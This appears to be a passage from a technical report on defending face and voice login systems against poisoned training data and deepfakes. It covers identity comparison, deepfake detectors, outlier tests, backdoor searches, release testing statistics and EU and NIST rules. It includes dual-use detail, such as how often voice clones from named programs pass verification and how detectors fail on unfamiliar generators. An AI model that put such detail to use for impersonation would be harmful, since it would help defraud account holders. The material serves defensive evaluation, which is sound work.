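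A hash can't show whether a sample was genuine when it arrived. If a paid contributor submits a cloned voice, the clone gets a valid hash like any other recording. Once a reviewer has found one such clone, the developer can use the source record to recheck everything else from the same contributor.

### Comparison with a trusted sample

The operator can compare the new sample with one it already trusts, such as the photo on a passport chip or a recording made in a bank branch. The comparison works as it does at login, but it requires an encoder that was not trained on the suspect data, because a poisoned encoder might already map the attacker's samples close to the user's.

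Checking each new sample against a trusted sample from the named person stops an attacker who submits his own face or voice under the user's name. At the NIST limit for false matches, only one stranger in 10,000 would match. The check also catches a clone of the user filed under someone else's name, since the clone won't match that person's trusted sample.

A good clone submitted under the user's name passes, because the comparison measures only how closely the sample resembles the user. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often this happens. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech per person. They compared the clones with the real speakers at a threshold that accepted 0.01% of strangers.

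| Cloning program | Average similarity to the speaker | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| RVC | 0.558 | 43.1% |

Genuine recordings of the same speaker usually score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the best clones score in the same range. Few bank customers have 20 minutes of clear speech online, and clones made from less speech might score lower.

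A larger test supports the same conclusion. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest collection from a series of public challenges on detecting fake speech. The paper's speaker encoder had an equal error rate of 5.2% against real recordings of other people and 32.1% against fakes that imitated the user.

The comparison also needs a trusted sample. A bank enrolling a customer's voice for the first time may have none, and a developer who scrapes the web may have only other scraped photos.

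### Deepfake detection

A deepfake detector classifies a sample as real or synthetic by checking for traces that generators leave. It does not check whose face or voice the sample contains, so it can catch clones that pass the identity comparison, but it accepts a real recording of an impostor.

Li and colleagues tested a detector called DeepSonar. It flagged 93.9% of accounts in which half of the recordings were clones of the user's voice. When the attacker inserted real recordings of his own voice instead, it flagged only 5.0% of accounts. It flagged 6.5% of normal accounts in the same test, so its alarms did not help detect real impostors.

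| Sample submitted under the user's name | Comparison with a trusted sample | Deepfake detector |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| Good clone of the user | Often passes | Fails if the detector recognises the generator's traces |
| Real recording of an impostor | Fails | Passes |

An operator therefore needs both checks. However, the clones in the DeepSonar test all came from one public program, and an attacker can choose a newer program.

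### Fakes from unfamiliar generators

Hong and colleagues trained a modern voice detector on clones from their three cloning programs. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with the same programs and 24.84% on fakes from eight other text-to-speech systems. The second test had only 157 real and 169 fake recordings, so chance could move the result by about seven percentage points either way. Even at the low end, the rate would be about 18%, more than 20 times the first result.

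Background noise also raised the error rate, from 0.83% to 16.24%. Adding simulated noise to the training data reduced it to 2.55%. Developers can't prepare for new generators as easily, because they don't know what traces those will leave. Kamel and colleagues describe existing defences against fake speech as largely reactive.

ASVspoof 5 tests this problem with eight attack programs in its training data, eight others in its development data and 16 more in its final test. Two standard detectors had equal error rates of 36.0% and 29.1% in the final test. The better detector's rate ranged from 8.9% to 60.0% depending on the attack. A rate above 50% means that it tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in an earlier paper, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, that entries to the public challenge did substantially better than these detectors.

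Some older collections also let detectors learn shortcuts, such as relying on the length of the silence before a person speaks. Attackers can easily change that length, so the organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed the silences to make real and fake recordings more alike. The older tests have become too easy in any case. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports that all six dedicated audio detectors it tested on a sample from ASVspoof 2019 had an AUROC above 0.978.

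AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine sample. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used it to test public detectors on suspicious media that people reported in 2024. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video detectors on clips from seven recent generators. *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (2026) gives results for a new detector, ConsistencyNet, on older collections and the 2024 videos.

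| Detectors | AUROC on older test data | AUROC on newer test data |
|---|---|---|
| Three for audio, Chandra and colleagues | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 |
| Three for images, Chandra and colleagues | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Three for video, Chandra and colleagues | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Nine for video, Shykula and colleagues | 0.76–0.94 | 0.44–0.70 |
| ConsistencyNet, for video | above 0.87 | 0.66 |

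The newer material differs from login selfies and enrolment recordings. The 2024 collection includes crowds, background music and political speeches, while the clips by Shykula and colleagues show people speaking in public. The figures are therefore more relevant to scraped training data than to enrolment.

Some detectors still work on fakes from new generators. ConsistencyNet had an average AUROC of 0.955 on eight face-swap programs it hadn't been trained on, though its training data did include other manipulated faces. *TwinD* (2026) describes a newer detector that averaged 0.956 on 17 unfamiliar generators of wholly synthetic faces, 0.208 more than the best earlier detector. This is strong evidence that detectors can improve, but the error rate is still high for a filter. If the scores of real and fake samples follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.956 corresponds to an equal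 error rate of about 11%.

When detectors fail on new generators, they may mostly accept fakes rather than reject real samples. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a detector trained on three generators still recognised real videos in other collections but did consistently poorly on fakes from generators it hadn't seen. A developer who tracked only the number of samples the filter removed would not notice the missed fakes.

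Retraining a detector on recent fakes improves its accuracy. Chandra and colleagues retrained the audio detectors on 60% of their material, and the best one then classified 86% of the rest correctly. The best commercial products reached 89% for audio, 82% for images and 78% for video. The 89% for audio may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

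### Outlier and clustering tests

The last check compares a person's samples with each other. The developer averages their embeddings and removes any sample whose embedding is too far from the average, or clusters the embeddings to see whether they form two groups. Sub-center ArcFace applies a similar idea during training.

The invented numbers from the enrolment example show what such a test can detect. If a recording typically scores 0.70 against its owner's centre, two recordings of the same person score about 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 against each other, and recordings of unrelated people score about 0. Ten recordings make 45 pairs, whose average similarity is 0.49 for a clean account, 0.39 if one recording comes from an impostor and 0.22 if five do.

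An account is easiest to notice when half its samples are the user's and half are not, although the test can't show which half is the user's. A single bad recording changes the average score less, but its comparisons with the other nine recordings all score near 0, so the operator can identify and remove it. A lookalike's samples would stand out less, and so would a set of morphs that resemble one another.

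Good voice clones are also hard to pick out as outliers. Wang, Delgado and colleagues plotted the embeddings of real and fake speech from ASVspoof 5 and name only four of the 32 attacks as outliers. For the three whose success at passing as the target speaker they report, the encoder's equal error rates were between 1.5% and 2.1%, close to the 1.9% for real speech from other people. These three were thus poor imitations that a comparison with a trusted sample would probably also have caught. The plot reduces each embedding to two numbers, so a test on the full embeddings might find more outliers.

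### How Guardian finds mixed voice accounts

Guardian, the detector that Li and colleagues built for mixed accounts, works as follows on an account with ten recordings:

1. It makes ten random pairs from the account's embeddings.
2. It arranges the 1,024 numbers of each pair in a square of 32 rows, alternating between the two embeddings, so that corresponding numbers are in neighbouring rows.
3. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to each patch of the square, compares these rows and estimates the probability that the account is mixed.
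4. Guardian compares the ten probabilities with those of the accounts in its training data. If most of the 11 closest accounts were attacked, it raises an alarm.

Guardian uses several pairs because nobody knows in advance which recordings are the attacker's. If five of the ten recordings are the attacker's, a random pair has a 5/9 (56%) chance of containing one recording from each person. Guardian detected 45.8% of attacked accounts with a single pair and 95.2% with ten pairs.

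The table compares Guardian with three earlier types of detector in a test where 5% of accounts were attacked.

| Method | Attacked accounts caught | Normal accounts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 75.4% | 46.8% | 54.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.3% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Fully connected network | 80.4% | 37.0% | 63.9% |
| Guardian | 95.2% | 5.7% | 94.4% |

Li and colleagues summarise the comparison as about 95% for Guardian against 60% for earlier methods. But the earlier methods received single embeddings, and one embedding can't show whether an account contains two voices. When Li and colleagues gave Guardian single embeddings too, it caught only 35.0% of attacked accounts. Much of its advantage therefore comes from comparing recordings with each other, which a far simpler test can also do.

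The Guardian paper describes a simple test that averages the similarity of all 45 pairs of an account's samples and uses a threshold that passes 95% of normal accounts. The paper doesn't report how many attacks this test caught, only that Guardian caught 27% of the attacks the test missed. Guardian therefore missed the other 73%. Since it missed only 4.8% of attacks overall, the attacks that get past the simple test can make up at most 4.8/0.73, or 6.6%, of all attacks. If both of Guardian's results come from the same mix of attacks, the simple test catches at least 93% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%, which is about as good as Guardian.

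Guardian did worse on the noisier recordings in VoxCeleb, where it caught 83.1% of attacked accounts and flagged 13.5% of normal ones. It caught only 13.6% of the accounts that contained clones of the user's voice, because all the samples in those accounts seem to come from one person.

### The retest by Mohammadi and colleagues

Guardian's results depend heavily on how many attacked accounts it learns from. Li and colleagues trained several encoders, each with different victims, and pooled the results so that there was one attacked account for every five normal ones. Without this step, Guardian caught only 26.6% of attacked accounts, although it flagged 0.6% of normal ones.

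In *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Guardian and kept the share of attacked accounts at 5% in training as well as testing. The original network found 55% of the attacked accounts. Their improved version gives more weight to mistakes on these accounts during training and has extra safeguards against memorising the training data.

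They also revised the final vote, in which Guardian combines the results from several pairs. Their version adds artificial examples of attacked accounts, made by blending real ones. The table shows the share of attacked accounts each version detected.

| Network | Before the vote | After the original vote | After the revised vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 55% | 36% | 48% |
| Improved, one convolutional block | 92% | 50% | 68% |
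| Improved, two convolutional blocks | 90% | 54% | 70% |

The 92% applies to the network alone, so 68–70% is the better estimate for a complete registration check. The vote lowered detection here but raised it in the study by Li and colleagues. This may be because Mohammadi and colleagues tested the network on pairs that always contained both people, while some of the pairs in the vote contained only one.

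The retest shows that the design does much worse without the rebalanced training data, as Li and colleagues had already found. It doesn't contradict the original 95%, which also came from a test with 5% of accounts attacked.

The published figures also don't fit a test in which 5% of accounts were attacked. For the original network, Mohammadi and colleagues report an accuracy of 89% and an F1 score of 0.68. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of attacked accounts caught. With R at 55%, P must be about 89%. With these values of P and R, the accuracy would be 89% only if about a fifth of the test accounts were attacked.

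In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues varied the number of attackers but kept the share of victims at 5%. The improved system caught 99% of attacked accounts when attackers made up 0.1% of users, or about two people, and 68% when they made up 10%. With only two attackers, the system may simply have learned their voices.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If p is the share of accounts attacked, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of normal accounts it flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

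p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

The table applies this to 100,000 accounts and a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds.

| Share attacked | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Nobody knows what share of enrolment samples are poisoned. If it were 0.05%, the rate of deepfake attempts that Group-IB found at an Indonesian lender, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

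A detector's precision in a published test can fall sharply in a collection where fakes are rarer. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, 99% of the images flagged by the best commercial image detector were fake. But about 63% of all the test images were fake, as suggested by another detector that flagged nearly every image and was right 63% of the time. The commercial detector caught 71% of the fakes, which implies a false alarm rate of about 1%. At those rates, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct in a collection where one image in 1,000 is fake.

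When 0.1% of accounts are attacked, a detector that catches 95% of attacks must flag no more than about one in 1,050 normal accounts for half of its alarms to be correct. Guardian without rebalanced training flags about a tenth as many normal accounts as the final version, which brings it closer to this limit, but it misses nearly three-quarters of attacks.

A second check can reduce false alarms. If it is also 95% accurate on both attacks and genuine samples, and its errors are unrelated to the first check's, requiring both to flag a sample raises the share of alarms that are correct from 1.9% to 27% but lowers the share of attacks caught to 90%. Li and colleagues suggest suspending the registration and having human experts investigate. That could work when one account contains two different voices, but people are poor judges of synthetic video. In an experiment by Shykula and colleagues,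 participants recognised only 52.6% of the fakes and mistook 24% of the real clips for fakes.

### The cost of discarding genuine samples

Outlier tests tend to remove unusual genuine samples, such as profile views, old photographs or recordings of people with heavy colds. This leaves less variety in the training data, which can make the encoder reject more genuine users. Removing 5% of genuine samples at random would probably do little harm. Setting doubtful samples aside for review would save some of the unusual ones, but it takes staff time.

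At enrolment, genuine users have to try again after a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings and its errors are independent, 19% of users who supply four recordings will have at least one flagged. In a group with a 15% false alarm rate, 48% of users will.

There is little evidence on which groups would lose the most genuine samples to screening. Chandra and colleagues found that retrained audio detectors were 7.21% less accurate on speech in languages other than English. That figure combines missed fakes with false alarms, so it doesn't show how many more genuine recordings a filter would discard. Accuracy fell by 17.94% with background music, but there the detectors missed many more fakes, which is the opposite of discarding genuine recordings. For images, the researchers found no significant difference by skin colour. They suspect that the detectors were too inaccurate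 overall for a difference to show.

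## Testing a trained model on genuine users before release

Screening lets some bad samples through, so the developer also has to check how the finished model behaves. In the basic test, people whose identity is certain try to log in, and the developer counts how often the new model rejects them or accepts someone else in their place. The test may miss harm to a few people, depending on who takes part and how the developer sets the threshold and adds up the errors.

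### A protected test set

The genuine samples should come from a source that an attacker can't reach, such as photos and recordings that staff took in person after checking a passport. The developer stores them apart from the training data, and nobody who prepares training data should be able to change them. Otherwise, an insider who poisons the training data could also alter the test samples.

Each person's samples should come from different days, devices and lighting, because almost any model would look good on photos from a single session. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, tested one encoder on 150,000 people, with four photos of each. With one false match in a million allowed, the encoder failed to match 18.5% of genuine pairs when they picked the photos at random, but only 0.85% when they used the first four on file, which looked more alike.

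The test set should include some people who have other samples in the training data, because poisoned samples labeled with their names can affect them directly. It should also include people who are absent from the training data, as most customers are. The developer reports the results for the two groups separately.

The developer then runs the same samples through both the old and new models. Everyone is enrolled afresh on each model, and the developer records whether the spoof detector or the matching step caused each rejection.

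Testing both models on the same attempts removes much of the effect of chance. Suppose that out of 1,000 genuine attempts, the old model rejects 10 and the new one rejects 22, including 8 that both reject. They disagree on 16 attempts, and the new model rejects 14 of them. If the models were equally good, each of the 16 would be equally likely to be rejected by either model, and the new model would reject 14 or more of them only 0.2% of the time. The same totals from two separate groups of 1,000 would be weaker evidence, because equally good models would produce a gap at least this large against the new model about 2.5% of the time.

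This comparison detects only changes between the old and new models. If the old model was already poisoned, both may reject the same person, and the difference will be zero. The developer therefore also needs a fixed limit on each user's errors and, ideally, a third encoder trained on unrelated data.

### How a new threshold can hide a shift

A new encoder may generally produce higher or lower scores, so it may need its own threshold. The developer should choose that threshold on separate data to give the required false match rate, and fix it before looking at the genuine users' results. If the new model is only the old one retrained, the developer should also test it at the current threshold.

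The danger is that someone adjusts the threshold until the overall false rejection rate looks normal again. In an invented example, poisoning lowers the genuine scores of 10% of users, and all scores follow bell curves.

| | Old model, threshold 0.60 | New model, threshold 0.60 | New model, threshold 0.585 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections, unaffected 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| False rejections, affected 10% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
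| False rejections overall | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Strangers accepted per 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Lowering the threshold brings the overall false rejection rate back to 1.0%, but the affected users are still rejected more than five times as often as before, and the system accepts about 40% more strangers.

### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose the old false rejection rate is 1% and the developer wants to notice a rise to 3%. The number of independent attempts needed is approximately

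n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ is the higher one. The value z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of noticing a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. With these numbers, the fraction is

(1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.1706) / 0.02 = 15.36

and its square is about 236.

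The formula allows fractional numbers of rejections. An exact calculation shows that 236 attempts, with an alarm threshold of six rejections, give a false alarm rate of 3.3% and a power of only 71%. Lowering the threshold to five raises the power to 84% but also raises the false alarm rate to 9%. With about 262 attempts and a threshold of six, the test comes very close to both targets.

Repeated attempts by one person are not independent, because someone with an unusual voice tends to fail repeatedly. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between their results is ρ, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many attempts as if they were independent. With ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, so a test that would need 236 independent attempts needs about 661, from 67 people.

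The developer also needs enough attempts from every group it wants to check. If it tests ten groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Reducing the chance to 0.5% per group lowers that to about 5%, but raises the number of independent attempts needed from each group to about 400.

### What zero errors can show

A test with no errors doesn't mean that the true error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of about

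3 / n

which is the rule of three. After 300 genuine attempts without a rejection, the false rejection rate could still be as high as 1%. To support a false match rate below one in 10,000, a developer would need 30,000 independent comparisons between different people without a single match.

The FIDO Alliance's test sizes fit this rule. At the stricter levels, 245 people form 29,890 pairs, so a test with no false acceptances would give an upper limit of 0.01% on the false acceptance rate. At the basic levels, 25 people form 300 pairs, which would give an upper limit of 1%. Both match the Alliance's own limits. But each person appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

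The rule is too rough for very small samples. If one user logs in successfully five times out of five, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45% for her false rejection rate.

### Why each user needs a separate error rate

Suppose poisoning raises the false rejection rate of 10 users out of 100,000 from 1% to 60%. The overall rate becomes

(99,990 × 1% + 10 × 60%) / 100,000 = 1.0059%

or about 1.006%. Noticing such a small rise in the overall rate, with the same false alarm rate and power as above, would take roughly 17.6 million independent attempts. An average can also miss false acceptances, as it did when overall accuracy barely moved in the mixed-enrolment attacks by Li and colleagues.

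Counting errors separately for each user makes it easy to notice when one user's error rate rises from 1% to 60%. The table shows what would happen if each of the 100,000 users made five genuine attempts.

| Rejections out of five that raise an alarm | Affected users found, of 10 | Other users flagged, of 99,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 9.1 | 98 |
| Three or more | 6.8 | 1 |

With the alarm threshold set at two, the operator could ask the roughly 107 flagged users for five more attempts each and apply the same rule again. On average, about eight of the ten affected users and almost nobody else would remain flagged.

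In reality, users don't all start with the same error rate. In a 1998 analysis of speaker recognition results, George Doddington and colleagues named four kinds of people:

- sheep, whom the system recognises easily
- goats, who are hard to match and account for many of the false rejections
- lambs, whom other people can easily imitate
- wolves, who are good at passing as others

A goat (a genuine user whom the system often rejects) with a long-standing rejection rate of 20% has a 26% chance of at least two rejections in five attempts. If 1,000 of the 100,000 users were like this, they would cause about 260 false alarms. The operator should therefore compare each user's results with that user's own results under the old model.

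Poisoning could move a person from one category to another. Cloned samples of a user filed under other names might turn that user from a sheep, whom the system recognises reliably, into a goat, whom it often rejects. An attacker who puts many users' names on his own recordings is trying to become a wolf, who is often accepted as other people. The developer counts false acceptances for each impostor to find wolves, and for each account to find lambs, the users who are easily impersonated. A mixed enrolment template, which combines samples of the user and the attacker, is harder to find because it makes the user a lamb only to the attacker, who is unlikely to be among the test's impostors.

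### Tests that include people from the training data

Developers also test on public collections, some of which contain the same people as the training data. In November 2026, Dai and colleagues reported that this overlap can make a face encoder's false non-match rate look more than ten times lower than it is for new people.

The tested encoder was trained on WebFace42M, a collection of web photos of about two million people. The test photos came from MS1MV3, the celebrity collection used in several of the label-noise experiments. A separate encoder, trained on other data, searched WebFace42M for the closest match to each person in MS1MV3 to find people who appeared in both.

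Even a person who is missing from a set of two million faces will have a fairly close match in it. The researchers therefore ran the same search for 4,000 people from WebFace42M, hiding each person's own entry, and chose a similarity threshold that only 0.1% of these searches exceeded. By that threshold, 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 were also in the training data.

The researchers removed those people from the test, merged duplicate identities and ran the same encoder again without retraining it. This left 10,102 people.

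| False matches allowed | Genuine pairs rejected, full test | Genuine pairs rejected, shared people removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 |

The smaller test set was not the reason. When the researchers drew 20 random subsets of the same size from the full test, the rate at one false match in a million stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%.

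Part of the increase arose because the encoder was worse at matching photos of unfamiliar people, and the rest came from the threshold. Training teaches the encoder to separate the people in the training set, so they rarely cause false matches, and including them in the test makes a lower threshold seem safe. At one false match in a million, the threshold was 0.339 on the full test and 0.527 without the people shared with the training set. At one in 10,000, the threshold hardly changed, and nearly all of the increase came from genuine pairs being harder to match.

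The order-of-magnitude claim applies only to very strict thresholds. At one false match in 10,000, NIST's limit for logins, the ratio was 3.6. The largest ratio was 13.9 (95% interval 11.5 to 17.2). At the same threshold, the other two encoders in the study had ratios of 11.3 and 6.6.

The random subsets also can't rule out every other difference between the people removed and the people left. A search by similarity is more likely to miss someone whose photos are blurred or mislabelled, and such people would then make up a larger share of the cleaned test and raise its error rate. Dai and colleagues measured overlap with only one training collection. They also cite an earlier experiment that did retrain encoders with and without shared people. Average accuracy differed by at most 1.01 percentage points, but it is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds.

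The IJB-C test collection had a similar problem. The search flagged 14.3% of its people as present in WebFace42M, although the makers of WebFace42M had said they had removed the overlap. One person checked 100 of the matches by eye and could reach a judgment on only 58. After weighting these results, Dai and colleagues estimated the real overlap at about 9.9%.

IJB-C is also too small for the strictest tests. Its 15.6 million comparisons between different people are only as informative as 2.7 million independent ones, so a test at one false match in a million is based on about 2.7 independent errors. Common rules require at least 10 or 30 errors, which give 95% margins of error of about ±62% and ±36%. The one-in-a-million results for flipped labels in the section on bad samples also come from IJB-C, so their exact values are uncertain.

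Overlap between the people in the training data and those in the test could also distort a release test. If a company trains its new model, but not the old one, on stored customer sessions, the new model may reject those customers less often simply because it was trained on their data. This improvement could hide harm from poisoning, which is another reason to report separate results for people who are absent from the training data.

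### Looking for a backdoor

A test on genuine users can't find a backdoor if nobody in the test presents the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) demonstrated this with small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They put a white square in the corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures and gave all the altered pictures the same false label. The square then produced that label 96.7% to 100% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points and sometimes rose slightly. The classifiers were simple, but Le Roux and colleagues' poisoned face encoders also did well on ordinary tests.

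A tester can try likely triggers, such as putting the same patterned glasses on two people or adding the same click to their recordings, and check whether the model identifies them as the same person. The tester should also run this test on the old model, because some patterns cause errors in clean models too. This method finds only the triggers the tester thinks to try.

*DECREE*, the method in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), automatically searches for a trigger pattern that makes the encoder give nearly the same embedding to many different images. A large enough pattern could do this to any encoder, but a backdoored one should need a much smaller pattern, so DECREE flags the encoder if the pattern it finds is below a certain size. The evaluation covered 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders and included an attack designed to evade the search. The encoders had learned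 general image features without identity labels, so the results may not apply to face recognition. Pattern size may also be a poor indicator for triggers that cover the whole face or change the speed of a voice.

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, tested a different method directly on face encoders. It runs every sample through two encoders and compares their embeddings. Since the two encoders arrange faces differently, a linear formula first translates one embedding into the other encoder's space:

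e′ = We + c

The researchers fitted the matrix W and the vector c on unlabelled photos. If the trigger makes one encoder represent the attacker as the victim while the other still represents the attacker correctly, e′ and the second embedding will have low similarity, and the system can raise an alarm.

The backdoors in the test linked one attacker, wearing a digital pattern, to one victim. The researchers tried ten combinations of encoders and patterns and set the alarm to flag a fixed share of ordinary photos.

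| Ordinary photos flagged | Photos with the trigger missed, on average | Range across the ten combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 14.5–91.3% |
| 1% | 22.1% | 0.6–49.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 0–12.8% |

At the 1% setting, pairs of clean encoders flagged no more than 4.2% of photos with the pattern, so the backdoor, not the pattern itself, caused most of the alarms. But an operator that wants to miss few attacks would have to accept alarms on about one in 20 genuine logins. Unnervik and colleagues kept only poisoned encoders in which the backdoor worked well, which left six for the smaller pattern.

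The method works even if both encoders have backdoors, as long as the backdoors differ. An attacker who poisons a popular public dataset could plant the same backdoor in both encoders, so they should be trained on unrelated data. The method checks individual samples, not whole models, so it can't detect a backdoor before release unless the test contains the trigger. This makes it more useful during live logins.

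### Release in stages, monitoring and rollback

Before release, the operator can run the new model alongside the old one. The old model still makes every decision, and the operator logs what the new model would have decided. This tests the new model on all active users without its errors locking anyone out. The new model needs its own template for each user, which the operator can compute only if it still has suitable enrolment samples.

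The operator can then switch a small share of users to the new model and gradually increase that share. A staged release limits how many people a bad model harms, but the early stages may not reveal a targeted attack. If 10 of 100,000 users are affected, a random 1% of users has only a 9.6% chance of including at least one of them, and a random 10% has a 65% chance.

In live use, the operator can't be sure whether a rejected attempt came from a genuine user or an impostor. It can estimate false rejections by counting the rejections after which the user enters a correct passcode or passes another strong check within a few minutes. This count misses genuine users who give up and includes impostors who know the passcode. False acceptances are harder to count because an attacker who gets in has no reason to report it.

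More frequent checks also require a lower false alarm rate per test. If the operator runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every day and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Lowering the rate to about 0.17% per day keeps that chance near 5%.

To be able to roll back the release, the operator has to keep the old encoder, its threshold, the old spoof detector and every user's old template. People who enrol during the rollout need templates for both encoders, or they will have to enrol again after a rollback. The operator should also decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, because it may be tempting to explain away a few complaints.

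A rollback removes the new model but not the poisoned samples in the training data, and retraining on the same data would probably bring the fault back. Rolling back also doesn't repair a template that an attacker corrupted at enrolment.

### Standards and law

Most of the relevant standards cover errors or attacks at login in more detail than poisoned training data.

| Document | Error testing | Deliberate attacks | Status |
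|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Terms and methods for measuring and reporting error rates | Outside its scope | Voluntary, 2021 edition |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Sets no error limits | Defines poisoning and reviews defences | Voluntary guidance, 2025 edition |
| NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) | At most one false match in 10,000 in each demographic group | Face recognition needs a spoof detector | Rules for US government services, 2025 edition |
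| FIDO certification | Limits on false acceptance and false rejection | Laboratory tests with fakes presented at login | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Provider must state accuracy levels | Measures against data poisoning | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest |

According to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), version 5.0 of FIDO's face verification certification requires more people in Level 2 tests and lowers the limits for both kinds of error. The changes are meant to bring the certification closer to NIST's guidelines, which call for an independent evaluation of biometric systems.

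According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Their instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. The systems must also be protected against attacks such as data and model poisoning, in proportion to their risks.

The original deadline for most of these systems was 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

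Annex III may not cover many face and voice logins. Its text, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, lists remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. This exclusion would normally apply to a bank's face login but not to a system that searches for faces in a crowd.

The rules apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market when they took effect only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended provision doesn't specify whether retraining an encoder on new data counts as a significant change, so a provider might argue that a retrained model is still exempt.
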